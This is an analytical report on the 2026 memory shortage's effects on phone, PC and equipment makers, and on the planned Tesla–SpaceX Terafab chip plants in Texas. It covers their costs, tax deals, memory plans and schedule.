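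Omdia's ranking gives no separate figure for Transsion, which is not among the five largest makers. But Transsion sells many of its phones in Africa, where shipments by all makers fell 39%, more than in any other region. Omdia reported that Africans still wanted phones but makers had become choosier about what they sent there. Some people in poorer countries bought refurbished phones or went back to feature phones, the simple kind with buttons.

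#### Too little memory, or too expensive?

It isn't clear whether phone makers couldn't get enough memory or were unwilling to pay for it. Omdia reported that Samsung's Android rivals faced limited memory supply as well as higher prices, and Counterpoint also described parts shortages.

But the average phone maker had about three months of memory in stock that quarter, enough to keep its assembly lines running. Some makers may have had almost none, but the average suggests that most of the drop in shipments came from phones nobody could sell at a profit. Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments shrink 20% in Q3/2026 as memory crisis reshapes competition* reported that makers were cutting back on low-margin phones because memory costs left them little room on price.

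Bloomberg was right that the DRAM shortage would lead these companies to make fewer phones, but much of the reduction came because higher memory prices squeezed their margins. Physical scarcity could play a larger part in 2027. IDC reported that some makers had raised their production plans despite weak sales because they expected parts to become harder to get. If sales stay weak, those makers will be left with unsold phones.

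### Qualcomm and Arm

Qualcomm sells processors to phone makers, and Arm licenses the designs on which almost all phone processors are based. A memory shortage can hurt both companies even if they can supply everything their customers want, because phone makers that build fewer phones need fewer processors.

The effect on Qualcomm may be larger than the fall in total phone shipments suggests, because Apple designs its own main processors and its steady sales don't help Qualcomm's processor business. Without Apple, phone shipments fell by about 24% in the third quarter, from about 262 million to 198 million. Qualcomm's revenue should fall by a smaller percentage than those shipments, because some of the lost sales would have been phones with competitors' processors, and phone makers are moving toward expensive models, which favors the expensive processors Qualcomm sells. Arm is less exposed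 because it also earns money from Apple's chips and from many products other than phones.

The two companies warned of more fallout but gave no figures for it in Bloomberg's article, so there is little to check except the direction. A fall of a fifth in phone shipments is certainly in the direction they warned of.

### Cisco, Arista and Atea

Cisco and Arista make networking equipment, which needs memory. Atea, a Norwegian company, supplies computers and other equipment to businesses and governments. Their customers include some of the organizations building data centers. A cloud company waiting for a switch to connect its servers will tolerate a price rise that would put off someone buying a phone.

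Cisco's shares had their worst fall in nearly four years when the company blamed memory for part of its weak profit outlook. Its warning was about margins, because it expected to lose profit even if customers kept buying.

Jayshree Ullal, Arista's chief executive, predicted that the memory shortage would favor companies that had planned ahead and could spend the money. The phone market has fit that prediction so far, since the two richest makers gained share. The PC market fits it less well, because Lenovo had planned ahead and still lost ground.

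Steinar Sonsteby of Atea described conditions in February as a storm that the company was handling day by day, but he made no forecast.

### Sony and Nintendo

The console reports call for more caution than anything else in Bloomberg's article. People familiar with Sony's thinking said the company was considering delaying its next PlayStation, and people familiar with Nintendo's plans said it was considering raising the price of the Switch 2. Either company could still decide against the change, and the report would have been accurate. The possible dates for Sony's console are 2028 and 2029, so it is not late yet.

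Other companies have shown that both ideas were realistic. Valve had planned to release its new Steam Machine, a small gaming computer, in early 2026, but delayed it because of memory prices. Wheatley (2026) noted in *Micron almost quadruples its revenue thanks to AI's insatiable demand* that Microsoft raised the price of its Xbox consoles.

Bloomberg also mentioned that the Switch 2 had added to demand in 2025 because its owners bought storage cards. Those cards contain NAND, so they did not add directly to the DRAM shortage.

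### The early forecasts beside the figures

Market researchers lowered their forecasts several times as memory prices rose. TrendForce had at first expected PC shipments to grow slightly in 2026.

| | PCs | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Early forecasts for 2026 | TrendForce: +1.7%, then −2.6% | Omdia in March: −7% |
| Other forecasts for 2026 | Gartner and IDC: −10% to −11% | Gartner and IDC: −8% to −9% |
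| Second quarter, actual | −3.8% | −6% |
| Third quarter, actual | −20.1% | −20% to −22% |
| Latest forecast for 2026 | IDC: −11.3% | Omdia: −12% |

Because the year began well, both annual forecasts can come true only if the holiday season is about as bad as the summer. Phone shipments grew 1% in the first quarter, by Omdia's count, and PC shipments also grew. Phone shipments then fell 6% in the second quarter and 20% in the third, so the three changes add up to −25%. If the four quarters of 2025 were about the same size, a 12% fall for the year requires the four changes to add up to −48%, which leaves a 23% fall for the last quarter. The same calculation for PCs gives a fall of at least 21%. The fourth quarter is usually a large one for phones, which makes the required fall a little smaller.

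If those forecasts hold, Gartner and IDC will have been nearly right about PCs and too optimistic about phones. The most optimistic forecasters had not expected memory prices to keep rising for so long.

Neither market looks likely to recover soon. IDC expects phone shipments to stay weak through 2027 and to recover in 2028 at the earliest. Omdia expects a further, smaller fall in 2027. IDC says unsold stock could bring discounts on PCs in the coming months, but not a return to the prices of a year ago. Gartner has predicted that laptops under $500 will stop making financial sense within two years, for much the same reason as the $150 phone.

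### Whether executives had reason to exaggerate

Almost everyone who warned about the shortage had something to gain from doing so. Talk of scarcity helps memory makers sign long contracts, and Micron expects its 26 multi-year agreements to bring in more than 35% of its revenue through 2030. Wheatley reported that Micron's shares also rose more than 500% in a year. Executives who own shares therefore have another reason to sound confident about demand.

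The sellers did not invent the shortage, though. Customers would not have paid prices that gave Micron an 87% gross margin if another supplier had been offering plenty of memory for less. Phone and PC makers also complained of a shortage, even though they had good reason to tell suppliers that memory was easy to find. The high margins show that memory was scarce, but they don't prove that memory makers were doing all they could to increase supply.

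The sellers' motives matter more when the sellers predict how long the shortage will last. Mehrotra's view that no end is in sight could easily be wrong, since some analysts expect supply to approach demand by mid-2027.

Memory buyers with poor results have a different temptation, which is to blame a worldwide shortage rather than a dull product. Memory was not the only problem in 2026. IDC also blamed the fall in PC shipments on a worsening economy and disrupted deliveries, and Omdia pointed to inflation and weak currencies in poorer countries. A PC maker that attributed its whole third-quarter decline to memory would be leaving out these causes and the effect of having shipped some machines early.

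A shortage that affects every company also can't fully explain why one did worse than its rivals. Oppo's shipments fell 39% and Xiaomi's 29%, though both depend heavily on cheap phones. The shortage probably explains most of the gap between either of them and Apple, but it explains less of the gap between Oppo and Xiaomi.

On the other hand, buyers sometimes have good reason to play a shortage down. If a buyer admits that its factory is running out of memory, suppliers learn that they can charge more, and investors worry, as Cisco discovered. The February warnings that proved too mild may have been honest mistakes, since most analysts made them too, but phone makers had little to gain by announcing then that their shipments would fall by a third.

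By telling customers to expect higher prices, Dell, Samsung and Xiaomi also gave people and shops a reason to buy early. That helped sales in the first half of the year and worsened the fall that followed. Customers who bought early probably benefited, because prices did rise.

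## Terafab: what is planned, agreed and built

In early December 2026 the Terafab consisted of two sites in Texas, with no report of a finished chip from either. Tesla was building a small research fab beside its car factory near Austin. SpaceX had just filed permit applications for the main plant in Grimes County, northwest of Houston. The companies have committed to only a small part of their enormous plans for that plant.

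### How the project grew

Musk described Terafab to Tesla's shareholders in November 2025 as a fab that would start at 100,000 wafers a month and might grow to 1 million. On the January earnings call it was still a Tesla project. SpaceX joined at the official launch on March 21, at a disused power plant in Austin, where Musk set a goal of one terawatt of AI computing hardware a year. Most of that hardware was to go into satellites, so SpaceX was now the main customer.

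The news site Electrek reported that the plant would use a two-nanometer process, start at 100,000 wafers a month and reach as many as 1 million. It also reported that Musk expected 100 to 200 billion AI and memory chips a year. Tom's Hardware noted that during the broadcast Musk gave no schedule and did not repeat the two-nanometer target.

The chip and wafer figures are inconsistent unless most of the chips will be tiny. A million wafers a month is 12 million a year, so each wafer would have to yield between 8,300 and 16,700 chips. A standard 300-millimeter wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters, which leaves 4 to 8.5 square millimeters per chip. A DRAM chip usually takes up tens of square millimeters, and a large AI processor several hundred.

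Intel joined the Terafab project on April 7. On Tesla's April 22 earnings call, Musk split the project into a research fab, which would come first, and a large plant. County filings in May linked the large plant to Grimes County, and the companies confirmed the site on August 6.

### What a terawatt of compute measures

A watt measures how fast a device uses energy, and a terawatt is a trillion watts. "A terawatt of compute a year" means that all the chips made in one year would draw a trillion watts if they ran at the same time. Data center companies often describe their size by the power they draw. On its August 4 earnings call, SpaceX (2026) reported 1.4 gigawatts of compute, or 0.0014 terawatts, and said it expected to pass 2 gigawatts by the end of the year.

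The unit measures how much power the chips draw, not how much computing they do. If a new processor performs twice as many calculations per watt, a terawatt of those processors does twice as much computing as a terawatt of the old ones. A fab could also reach the goal sooner by making chips that draw more power, without processing more wafers.

At 130 kilowatts per cabinet, the figure used earlier for Nvidia's NVL72, a terawatt a year would mean 7.7 million cabinets containing about 550 million AI processors. Musk put the world's present output at roughly 20 gigawatts a year, a fiftieth of the goal. American power stations generate about half a terawatt on average, so running one year's chips would take about twice that much.

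Musk wants to put most of Terafab's chips in orbit, where they could run on sunlight. He expects to need 100 to 200 gigawatts of new chips a year on Earth and about a terawatt in space. The satellite design he showed in March had 100 kilowatts of power, so SpaceX would have to launch about 10 million satellites a year to reach a terawatt.

Assuming each robot's computer draws 500 watts, ten million Tesla robots would account for only 5 gigawatts, or 0.5% of the goal. In January Musk had argued that Tesla needed a fab because it would run short of chips for cars and robots. A fab built to prevent that shortage could be far smaller than the one he announced in March.

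### The research fab at Giga Texas

Tesla broke ground on the research fab in April, on the north side of its Giga Texas site. Musk put the cost at roughly $3 billion and the capacity at "maybe a few thousand wafers per month". He said the fab was "really intended to try out ideas".

The building is supposed to hold logic, memory and packaging lines, and equipment for making masks, the patterned plates through which a machine projects a circuit onto a wafer. A company that designs chips normally orders its masks, has a fab process the wafers and then often sends them elsewhere for packaging. It can wait months to learn whether a change worked. Musk wants to shorten that wait by doing every step in one building, and said he knew of nowhere else that did so.

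At 3,000 wafers a month, the research fab would have 3% of the capacity Musk first proposed for the Terafab and 0.3% of the eventual goal. Tesla could learn a lot about making chips there, but the fab would add very little to the supply. ConstructConnect's *Project Spotlight* reported that SpaceX called it a precursor to the Terafab.

Zafar (2026) reported in June, in *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager*, that Gary Jiang had moved to Austin to lead the chip effort after 18 years at Intel, where he ran fabs in Arizona. Drone footage published that summer showed work on the research fab's foundations. Basenor's *TERAFAB's First Project* gave the third quarter of 2026 as the start date for installing tools, the machines that process wafers. That would have been very quick, because tools can't be installed until the clean room is finished. Basenor sells Tesla car accessories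 and is not a strong source on chip factories.

### The main plant in Grimes County

The main plant is planned for Gibbons Creek Reservoir, on the site of a former coal-fired power station. FOX 4's *Gov. Greg Abbott announces $16.8 billion SpaceX chip manufacturing plant in Texas* (2026) described a single building of 100 million square feet that would house logic, memory and advanced packaging. On one level, that floor space would cover about 2,300 acres. KTRH's *Elon Musk Breaks Ground on Massive Semiconductor Plant Northwest of Houston* (2026) called it five times larger than the largest building in China.

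Wit Tech LLC, a company linked to Musk, has contracted to buy more than 6,000 acres, according to Particle.news' *Grimes County Approves 35-Year Tax Abatement for SpaceX’s Proposed Terafab*.

Published costs range from $16.8 billion to $119 billion because they cover different amounts of building. The county's filings in May contain estimates of $55 billion for the "initial phases" and up to $119 billion for all phases. In August the companies announced about $16.8 billion for the first phase alone. The $55 billion may cover two or more phases, so the August figure is not necessarily a cut. The August figure is also not comparable with the $20 billion to $25 billion that news reports gave at the March launch, before the companies had named a site. The figures published for the first phase cover cost, floor space and jobs, but not wafer output, so it is hard to judge what the $16.8 billion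 would buy.

### Who owns it and who pays

News reports call the Terafab a joint venture of Tesla and SpaceX. In April Musk said the plan so far was for Tesla to build the research fab and SpaceX the first phase of the large plant, and that both boards would have to approve any such arrangement. By August the funding plan seemed to have changed. Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026) attributed the first phase's spending to both companies, as SpaceX itself did. But the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026) named only SpaceX as the builder, and the state offered its $30 million grant to SpaceX. How the two companies will split the cost is unclear.

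SpaceX's registration statement, filed on May 20 before its initial public offering, described the Terafab as being in the "very early stages". SpaceX and Tesla had agreed only on a general framework and would have to negotiate each project separately. They had not settled the financial terms or who would own the resulting technology. Neither Tesla nor Intel had any obligation to stay in the partnership.

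Companies tend to sound gloomy in these documents because investors can sue over risks a company failed to mention. But whether a partner can leave depends on the contract, however gloomy the document sounds. SpaceX may have signed firmer agreements with Tesla and Intel since May, but the August announcement of a site and a budget does not show that it has.

SpaceX could easily afford the first phase by itself. It spent $18.4 billion on capital projects in the second quarter of 2026 and ended June with $100 billion in cash and securities. All the phases together, however, would cost about six and a half quarters of capital spending at that rate.

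Even so, the Terafab barely came up on the August 4 call, two days before the public announcement. Chief financial officer Bret Johnsen named the Starship rocket, Starlink satellites and AI computing as the areas in which SpaceX would invest aggressively. When John Godyn, an analyst at Citigroup, mentioned the Terafab in a question about future capital needs, Johnsen gave no figure for it.

On the same call Musk said SpaceX would use only Nvidia hardware for its new computing capacity. He described its first AI satellites, due to start launching in 2027, as essentially modified Nvidia computers. SpaceX's current AI plans therefore don't depend on the Terafab opening on time, though it expects to use radiation-hardened Terafab chips in later satellites.

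Eastmoney's *算力狂飙、星舰高飞！SpaceX财报会* (2026) reported after SpaceX's October 20 call that SpaceX was exploring a possible merger with Tesla, which would settle which company pays for the plant. While the companies remain separate, Tesla's shareholders have good reason to ask how much their company will pay for a plant intended mainly for satellites.

### Intel and the 14A process

Intel brings chipmaking experience that Tesla and SpaceX lack. It is one of three companies that make two-nanometer-class logic chips, along with TSMC and Samsung. SpaceX said in its filing that it expected Intel to contribute expertise in designing, making and packaging very fast chips.

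On April 22 Musk said the Terafab would use 14A, Intel's next process after its two-nanometer class. The name refers to 14 angstroms, or 1.4 nanometers, though such names no longer match the size of any particular part of a chip. A process is the sequence of steps, materials and machine settings that turns a blank wafer into working circuits. Developing one takes years, so using Intel's would save Tesla and SpaceX a great deal of work. But 14A was unfinished. Musk expected it to be "probably fairly mature or ready for prime time" when the Terafab expanded, so the Terafab's schedule depends partly on Intel's.

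14A is also a process for logic, not memory, and Intel left the DRAM business in the 1980s. Intel could therefore help with the processors and packaging but still leave Musk without a source of memory, which he called perhaps "an even bigger limiter".

### The tax agreements and what they require

Grimes County's commissioners approved a tax agreement with SpaceX on June 3. From 2027 to 2036, SpaceX will pay the county a fixed $20 million a year instead of county property tax on what it builds. In return, SpaceX must invest at least $5 billion in the plant by the end of 2030 and create at least 1,800 full-time jobs there by the end of 2035.

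The full tax exemption lasts ten years, although Particle.news described this as a 35-year, 100% exemption. For the next 25 years, under a second agreement, the county will collect its taxes and refund any amount above $20 million a year from the part that pays for its general operations. Particle.news also reported an upfront payment of $10 million. If the county keeps $20 million in each of the 35 years, it will receive $710 million, including the upfront payment.

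The fixed payment is a better deal for SpaceX the more it builds. The $20 million is equivalent to an annual tax of 0.4% on the minimum investment of $5 billion, about 0.12% on $16.8 billion, and less than 0.04% on $55 billion. The real percentages would be somewhat higher, because chipmaking machines lose taxable value as they age. The fixed sum at least gives the county predictable revenue that doesn't shrink as the machines lose value.

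Basenor's *Terafab Construction* reported that the Anderson-Shiro and Iola school districts approved $1.66 billion in tax breaks on July 15. In August, the governor's office, the Anderson-Shiro district and a company named TeraFab AI, LLC signed an agreement under a state program for attracting large investments. The agreement limits the plant's taxable value for school operating taxes.

The minimum commitments are well below the public goals:

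| Main plant | Public or reported goal | Minimum in the county agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $16.8 billion in the first phase, up to $119 billion in all | $5 billion by the end of 2030 |
| Jobs | At least 3,000 | 1,800 by the end of 2035 |
| Volume production | By the third quarter of 2028 | |
| Capacity | 1 million wafers a month after 2032 | |

SpaceX could meet the investment requirement by spending 30% of the first phase's cost, but the agreement doesn't force it to build even that much. Texas law requires such agreements to let a county recover the taxes it gave up if the owner doesn't make the promised improvements, so a company that abandons the project loses its tax break. That penalty would deter a company that has already spent billions much more than one that has barely begun.

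### Power, water and objections

SpaceX plans to power the plant with its own natural gas generators and "very large" batteries. Electrek noted that the plan did not include Tesla's solar panels. Generating its own power would spare SpaceX a long wait for a large grid connection, but the generators would be a new source of exhaust at a site where the coal station has already closed.

Fabs also need a lot of very clean water, because they rinse each wafer many times between steps. SpaceX says it will take its industrial water from Gibbons Creek Reservoir rather than from the ground. The reservoir dates from 1981 and used to cool the coal station. The American Bazaar reported that commissioners heard the same promise at the June hearing, along with plans for the plant to have its own fire and emergency medical teams. Using the reservoir addresses well owners' worry about groundwater, but it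 doesn't settle how much water the plant will use in a dry year or what will happen to the waste water.

Some residents object to the plant's likely effects on the environment, house prices and rural life, and say the county rushed the approval. Marie Egyed of Grimes County Citizens for Responsible Development told the commissioners that their handling of the project would invite "distrust, backlash and possible future litigation". The dates partly support the complaint about speed. The county published notice of the tax hearing in May and approved the agreement on June 3, two months before SpaceX and Tesla publicly confirmed the site.

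### How far construction has got

Headlines have announced the start of construction at the main plant at least twice. KTRH reported on August 13 that Musk was breaking ground, a week after SpaceX used the same phrase for its own announcement. ConstructConnect found that the August announcement gave no timeline for Grimes County and named no contractors, designers or construction managers. Basenor reported that crews were still clearing land in mid-August. *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (Frank, 2026) still called the plant a "proposed facility" in October.

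The school tax agreement lists a construction period from December 1, 2026 to December 31, 2028. On December 3, Graves (2026) reported in *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* that SpaceX had filed permits as that period opened. As in August, "breaks ground" in the headline is not good evidence that work on the fab itself has started. The safest reading is that SpaceX has prepared land and is now seeking permits for the first structures or starting to build them.

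Musk said on SpaceX's October 20 call that SpaceX and Tesla aim to reach volume production by the third quarter of 2028, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). He called the schedule "very aggressive" and put "big error bars" on it because "we don't know if we will actually achieve this or not".

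If construction began on December 1, the companies would have 19 to 22 months to put up the building, install the tools and produce chips in quantity. The construction period in the tax agreement runs for another three months. The two dates leave no slack, but both can be right, since a chipmaker can start production in one part of a plant while builders work on the next.

### What is known about memory

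Both sites are supposed to make memory, but very little else about the memory plans is public. Musk included memory when he described the research fab in April. Area Development's *SpaceX Plans Grimes County, Texas, Terafab Operations* (2026) lists the manufacture, packaging and testing of "AI, logic, and memory chips" for the main plant. "Memory" could mean HBM, conventional DRAM, NAND or a mixture.

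The only figure for Terafab's planned output comes from unofficial reports in November. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*, citing Financial News, reported that Terafab had informally told equipment makers it was aiming for 1 million wafers a month after 2032, about 700,000 of them for memory and the rest for logic. TMTPost's *马斯克Terafab目标曝光* gave the same split but set the target for 2032 itself. The difference in dates may come from translation. TMTPost put Samsung's DRAM capacity at 650,000 to 700,000 wafers a month, so a company that has never made memory would match the largest DRAM maker in about six years. Tom's Hardware noted that the comparison holds only if all of Terafab's memory is DRAM.

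The reported 70% share for memory would suit a plant that makes AI processors with HBM beside them, although no announcement names HBM. Nvidia's Blackwell processor has two large logic chips that together measure about 1,600 square millimeters. Its 192 gigabytes of HBM consist of 64 memory chips in eight stacks. If each memory chip measures about 110 square millimeters, the memory takes up more than four times as much silicon as the logic.

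The reported goal is far more memory than Tesla's own products would need. A rough but reasonable estimate is that a wafer yields 2,000 gigabytes of conventional DRAM. At 16 gigabytes a car, Tesla's third-quarter production would have used about 1,200 wafers a month. Ten million robots a year with 64 gigabytes each would use about 27,000 a month, or 4% of the goal. Nearly all the remaining capacity would have to serve data centers, satellites or outside customers.

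Another reason to be cautious about the 700,000 figure is that its audience was toolmakers. A newcomer that wants toolmakers to take it seriously and reserve machines for it ahead of established customers has a strong incentive to describe its future orders as large. Hsiao (2026), in *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity*, reported that Terafab was courting Japanese and Korean suppliers of equipment and materials, and that suppliers and analysts doubted both the schedule and the demand.

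Tom's Hardware reported that Terafab's buyers visited Japan and asked some toolmakers to deliver within months. The main plant's building will not be ready by then, so those tools are more likely to be for the research fab. Tom's Hardware did not say whether they were for memory or logic.

| Memory plans as of early December 2026 | Research fab | Main plant |
|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | Not announced | Not announced |
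| Manufacturing process | Not announced | Not announced |
| Partner with memory experience | None announced | None announced |
| Volume | Part of a few thousand wafers a month | 700,000 wafers a month after 2032, unconfirmed |

Musk told investors on August 4 that memory was the "limiting factor" for AI, with output growing about 20% a year and demand growing 200% or more. Yet he has named a process and a partner only for the logic part of the Terafab. Tesla's only publicly known arrangement for memory is the allocation that Micron agreed to supply.

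## Build a fab or run out of chips: Musk's argument examined

Musk's remark about the chip wall gives Tesla two choices, to run out of chips or to build a fab. Building one is the right choice only if all of these claims hold:

1. Musk's companies will need far more chips within a few years.
2. Existing suppliers will not expand enough, in logic or in memory.
3. Long contracts, prepayments or paying for a supplier's new plant cannot close the gap.
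4. A company that has never made chips can build a working fab in time.
5. The fab should make memory as well as logic, and should be in the United States.

The answers depend heavily on which products the chips are for. Existing makers could probably supply the small amount of memory that Tesla's cars and robots would need, but SpaceX's satellites might need far more than even the largest reported plan for the Terafab would produce.

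### Cars, robots and satellites

The DRAM needs of Tesla's cars are the easiest to check because the company already makes them. At 16 gigabytes each, the cars take about 1,200 wafers a month. That number will probably grow even if car sales don't. Xebec (2026) recorded in *Tesla Earnings Call*, a set of notes on a chip industry forum, that Tesla's improved AI4 chip would have 32 gigabytes, twice as much as before. If every car had two of these chips, Tesla would need about 5,000 wafers a month at its present output.

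Robotaxis add less to Tesla's demand for chips than one might expect, because a robotaxi needs the same computer as a privately owned car. Tesla would need extra chips to refit older cars, but only once. If it put 64 gigabytes of memory into each of four million cars over two years, it would use another 5,300 wafers a month.

Ten million robots a year, also with 64 gigabytes each, would take 27,000. Tesla is nowhere near selling that many robots. But even if the whole forecast came true, cars, refits and robots together would use about 37,000 memory wafers a month, roughly 2% of the world's capacity. (Samsung's estimated capacity and its share of DRAM revenue suggest that all makers together can process about 1.9 million wafers a month.)

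Nearly all the remaining demand is for orbital data centers. SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it might eventually deploy millions of AI satellites. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, an investment newsletter from Cape Fear Advisors, reported that SpaceX had filed plans with the US communications regulator in January for a constellation of one million. At 100 kilowatts each, a million satellites would draw 100 gigawatts. A Terafab that met its goal of a terawatt a year could equip all of them in about five weeks.

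SpaceX has not launched its first AI satellite, so nobody knows whether computing in orbit will be profitable. It does need chips on Earth, where it spent $7.7 billion on AI equipment and buildings in the first quarter of 2026. However, it has chips to spare for the moment. Cape Fear Advisors reported that SpaceX agreed in June to lease Google the computing capacity of 110,000 Nvidia processors. If those processors draw as much power as the ones in an NVL72 rack, they account for about a seventh of the 1.4 gigawatts SpaceX reported in August.

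Musk could answer that a fab takes years to build, so anyone who waits for proof of demand will start too late. That is a good reason to buy land, hire engineers and run a research fab, but a much weaker reason to choose a terawatt as the goal.

### How much memory a terawatt needs

A terawatt would power 7.7 million of Nvidia's NVL72 cabinets at 130 kilowatts each. According to Tom's Hardware, the brokerage Bernstein assumed a similar 120 kilowatts for a cabinet of Rubin processors, the generation after Blackwell, and 600 kilowatts for one with the later Rubin Ultra.

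Each NVL72 holds 13.4 terabytes of HBM, so 7.7 million of them would hold about 103 exabytes (103 million terabytes). The world's DRAM makers process about 23 million wafers a year. If a wafer yields 2,000 gigabytes of conventional DRAM or a third as much HBM, and 23% of wafers go to HBM, they produce just under 40 exabytes a year in total.

| | Memory | DRAM wafers a year |
|---|---|---|
| World output, all kinds of DRAM | just under 40 exabytes | 23 million |
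| HBM for one terawatt of cabinets | 103 exabytes | 155 million |
| Low-power memory in the same cabinets | 131 exabytes | 65 million |
| Terafab's reported memory plan, if it made only HBM | 5.6 exabytes | 8.4 million |

The HBM for one year's goal would therefore take more than two and a half times the world's present DRAM output, and nearly seven times as many wafers as the world now uses for DRAM. These are rough estimates, and chips will get denser by the 2030s. But the reported plan of 700,000 memory wafers a month would supply HBM for only about 54 gigawatts of cabinets. To supply a terawatt, each wafer would have to hold about 18 times as much memory as now, or the computers would have to use far less memory per watt.

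Other estimates of the wafers needed differ widely. Bernstein estimated 7 million to 18 million a month for processors and memory together, with HBM taking the largest share, and an investment of $5 trillion to $13 trillion, Longport reported. Another analysis from Tom's Hardware put HBM alone at 15.8 million wafers a year, or about 1.3 million a month, and the total cost at well over $4 trillion. Its wafer figure looks too low, because each wafer would have to yield 6.5 terabytes of HBM to reach 103 exabytes, about ten times the amount assumed here. Bernstein's cost range may be too high, because Bernstein assumed smaller memory fabs than the industry usually builds.

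All of these estimates far exceed what the companies have budgeted. The investor Ron Baron suggested the project might eventually cost $1 trillion, and Musk accepted that the total could reach that scale in stages, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ's *马斯克Terafab的疯狂计划* (2026). Even $1 trillion would be a fraction of Bernstein's lowest estimate.

### Will suppliers expand enough?

Memory makers are expanding slowly. Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab*, reported that the first machines at SK Hynix's new site would handle about 20,000 wafers a month, around 1% of world capacity. Saleem (2026), in *SK hynix May Add Just One-Sixth Of Its Planned New Memory Capacity*, reported that SK Hynix may add only a sixth of its planned new capacity by 2028, and that Samsung and SK Hynix would need a decade to bring other huge new sites in South Korea fully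 into use.

Musk made the same case to Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, in a recorded conversation on June 8. He said existing makers would fall short of expected demand even under their own best-case assumptions.

But suppliers respond to demand. TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona from $65 billion to $165 billion in March 2025, and to $265 billion in July 2026. CXMT plans two more fabs, each with a capacity of 100,000 wafers a month. Either one could make more than twice the memory that Tesla's cars and robots would need in the forecast above. Musk's companies might not be able to use CXMT's memory, since the Pentagon put it on a list in June of companies linked to China's military and SpaceX does a lot of defense work. CXMT's output would still help them indirectly, because customers who bought from it would leave more of the other makers' chips for everyone else.

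Memory makers also have a sensible reason for caution, which is that they have built too much before. A customer who wants them to expand faster can take over some of that risk by promising to buy the output. (Saleem suggests a less innocent reason, that slow expansion supports a lawsuit accusing memory makers of fixing prices. It could do so, but a maker that simply feared another glut would behave in the same way.)

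The claim that suppliers will not make enough chips is therefore doubtful for cars and robots. It is almost certainly true for a terawatt a year, since no supplier is planning anything close to that, but the Terafab plan does not include enough memory for it either.

### Contracts instead of a fab

A company that needs more chips can sign a long-term supply contract, pay in advance, or fund a supplier's new production line in return for some of its output. Musk omits these options when he presents the choice as building a fab or running out of chips.

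Tesla already uses long contracts for logic chips. In July 2025 Samsung agreed to make AI6, the chip after AI5, for Tesla at its new plant in Taylor, Texas, under a $16.5 billion contract that runs to the end of 2033. The first phase of the Terafab is supposed to cost almost exactly the same amount. Under the contract, Tesla gets finished chips from a company that has made them for decades, and Samsung is responsible for getting the factory working.

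SpaceX has done less to secure its chips. It told investors that it had no long-term contracts with many of its direct chip suppliers, Reuters reported in *Musk Warns of Likely SpaceX Chip Shortage, Aims to Make GPUs In-House*. It also warned that it might not get enough AI hardware for its plans in orbit even with the Terafab's output, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX admits it can't find enough chips for orbital AI yet*. Because SpaceX lacks many of these contracts, its possible shortage is weak evidence that contracts are not enough.

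It could afford to. Micron's 26 long-term agreements secured a combined $32 billion in prepayments and other financial commitments. The Terafab's first-phase budget is $16.8 billion, more than half of that. At the $1.50 per gigabit that Apple was reportedly paying in September, that budget would buy 1.4 exabytes of DRAM, enough for about 22 million robots with 64 gigabytes each. Micron might refuse to sell that much to one customer, but an offer that large would make Tesla and SpaceX hard to ignore.

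A contract for existing output only moves chips from one buyer to another, and in 2026 the cloud companies secured that output first. Paying for a new production line adds to supply, but the supplier still controls the schedule. For example, according to Xebec's notes, Samsung is doing the engineering for the improved AI4, so Tesla has to wait for Samsung to finish.

Tesla also wants to test new designs quickly. *曝马斯克 Terafab 晶圆厂拟向阿斯麦下达 400 亿美元订单* (吴, 2026) reported that the Terafab is meant to shorten the design cycle from 6–9 months to a few weeks by putting every step in one place. No ordinary supply contract offers that, but this benefit comes from the research fab, which Tesla could build without the main plant.

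Musk's own companies also appear to regard contracts as a workable fallback. 吴 reported that if the Terafab falls behind, Tesla and the Terafab may have Intel make Tesla's next chips in Intel's own fabs.

#### Is the Terafab a bargaining tool?

A buyer that might start making its own chips can often get better terms from its suppliers. Musk denied on the April call that this was the Terafab's purpose. According to Xebec's notes, he said it was meant to ensure "enough chips down the road". Xebec described the notes as partly paraphrased, so his exact wording is less certain than the substance of his denial, although The Next Web later printed nearly the same words as a direct quotation.

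The denial is weak evidence, since someone who wanted leverage would also deny it. The plan can also put pressure on suppliers whatever Musk intends. Micron agreed to its allocation for Tesla within a few months of the Terafab's launch, which is consistent with leverage, but a supplier might do the same for any well-known customer. If leverage were the only aim, though, the companies would have little reason to spend $3 billion on a research fab.

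Electrek (2026) suspected that the motive was instead to help sell SpaceX shares, because the launch and Intel's arrival came in the two months before SpaceX featured the project prominently in the document for its share sale. That motive may explain the timing and size of the announcement, but SpaceX has kept spending time and money on the project since the sale.

### Can a newcomer build a fab by 2028?

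Recent projects suggest that the Terafab's schedule is about twice as fast as it should be.

| Fab | Start | Production | Time | Output at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | Announced in May 2020 | Early 2025 | Nearly 5 years | 10,000 wafers a month |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | Announced in December 2022 | Planned for late 2027 | About 5 years | |
| CXMT, first fab | Company founded in May 2016 | By December 2019 | About 3½ years | 20,000 wafers a month |
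| Terafab, main plant | Launched in March 2026 | Planned for the third quarter of 2028 | About 2½ years | |

TSMC is the world's most experienced maker of logic chips, and it was using a process that already worked in Taiwan. It still missed its original target of starting in 2024 at 20,000 wafers a month.

After finishing the building, a chipmaker has to install the machines, connect them to gas and water, adjust hundreds of steps and find out why chips fail. TSMC finished building its second Arizona fab in 2025 but expects volume production only in the second half of 2027. The share of chips that work, called the yield, starts low. A fab that processes 30,000 wafers a month, with 100 large chips on each, makes 900,000 working chips a month at a yield of 30% and 2.4 million at 80%. The fab costs nearly the same to run in both cases. JRJ reported that TSMC took almost two years to raise the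 yield of its three-nanometer process.

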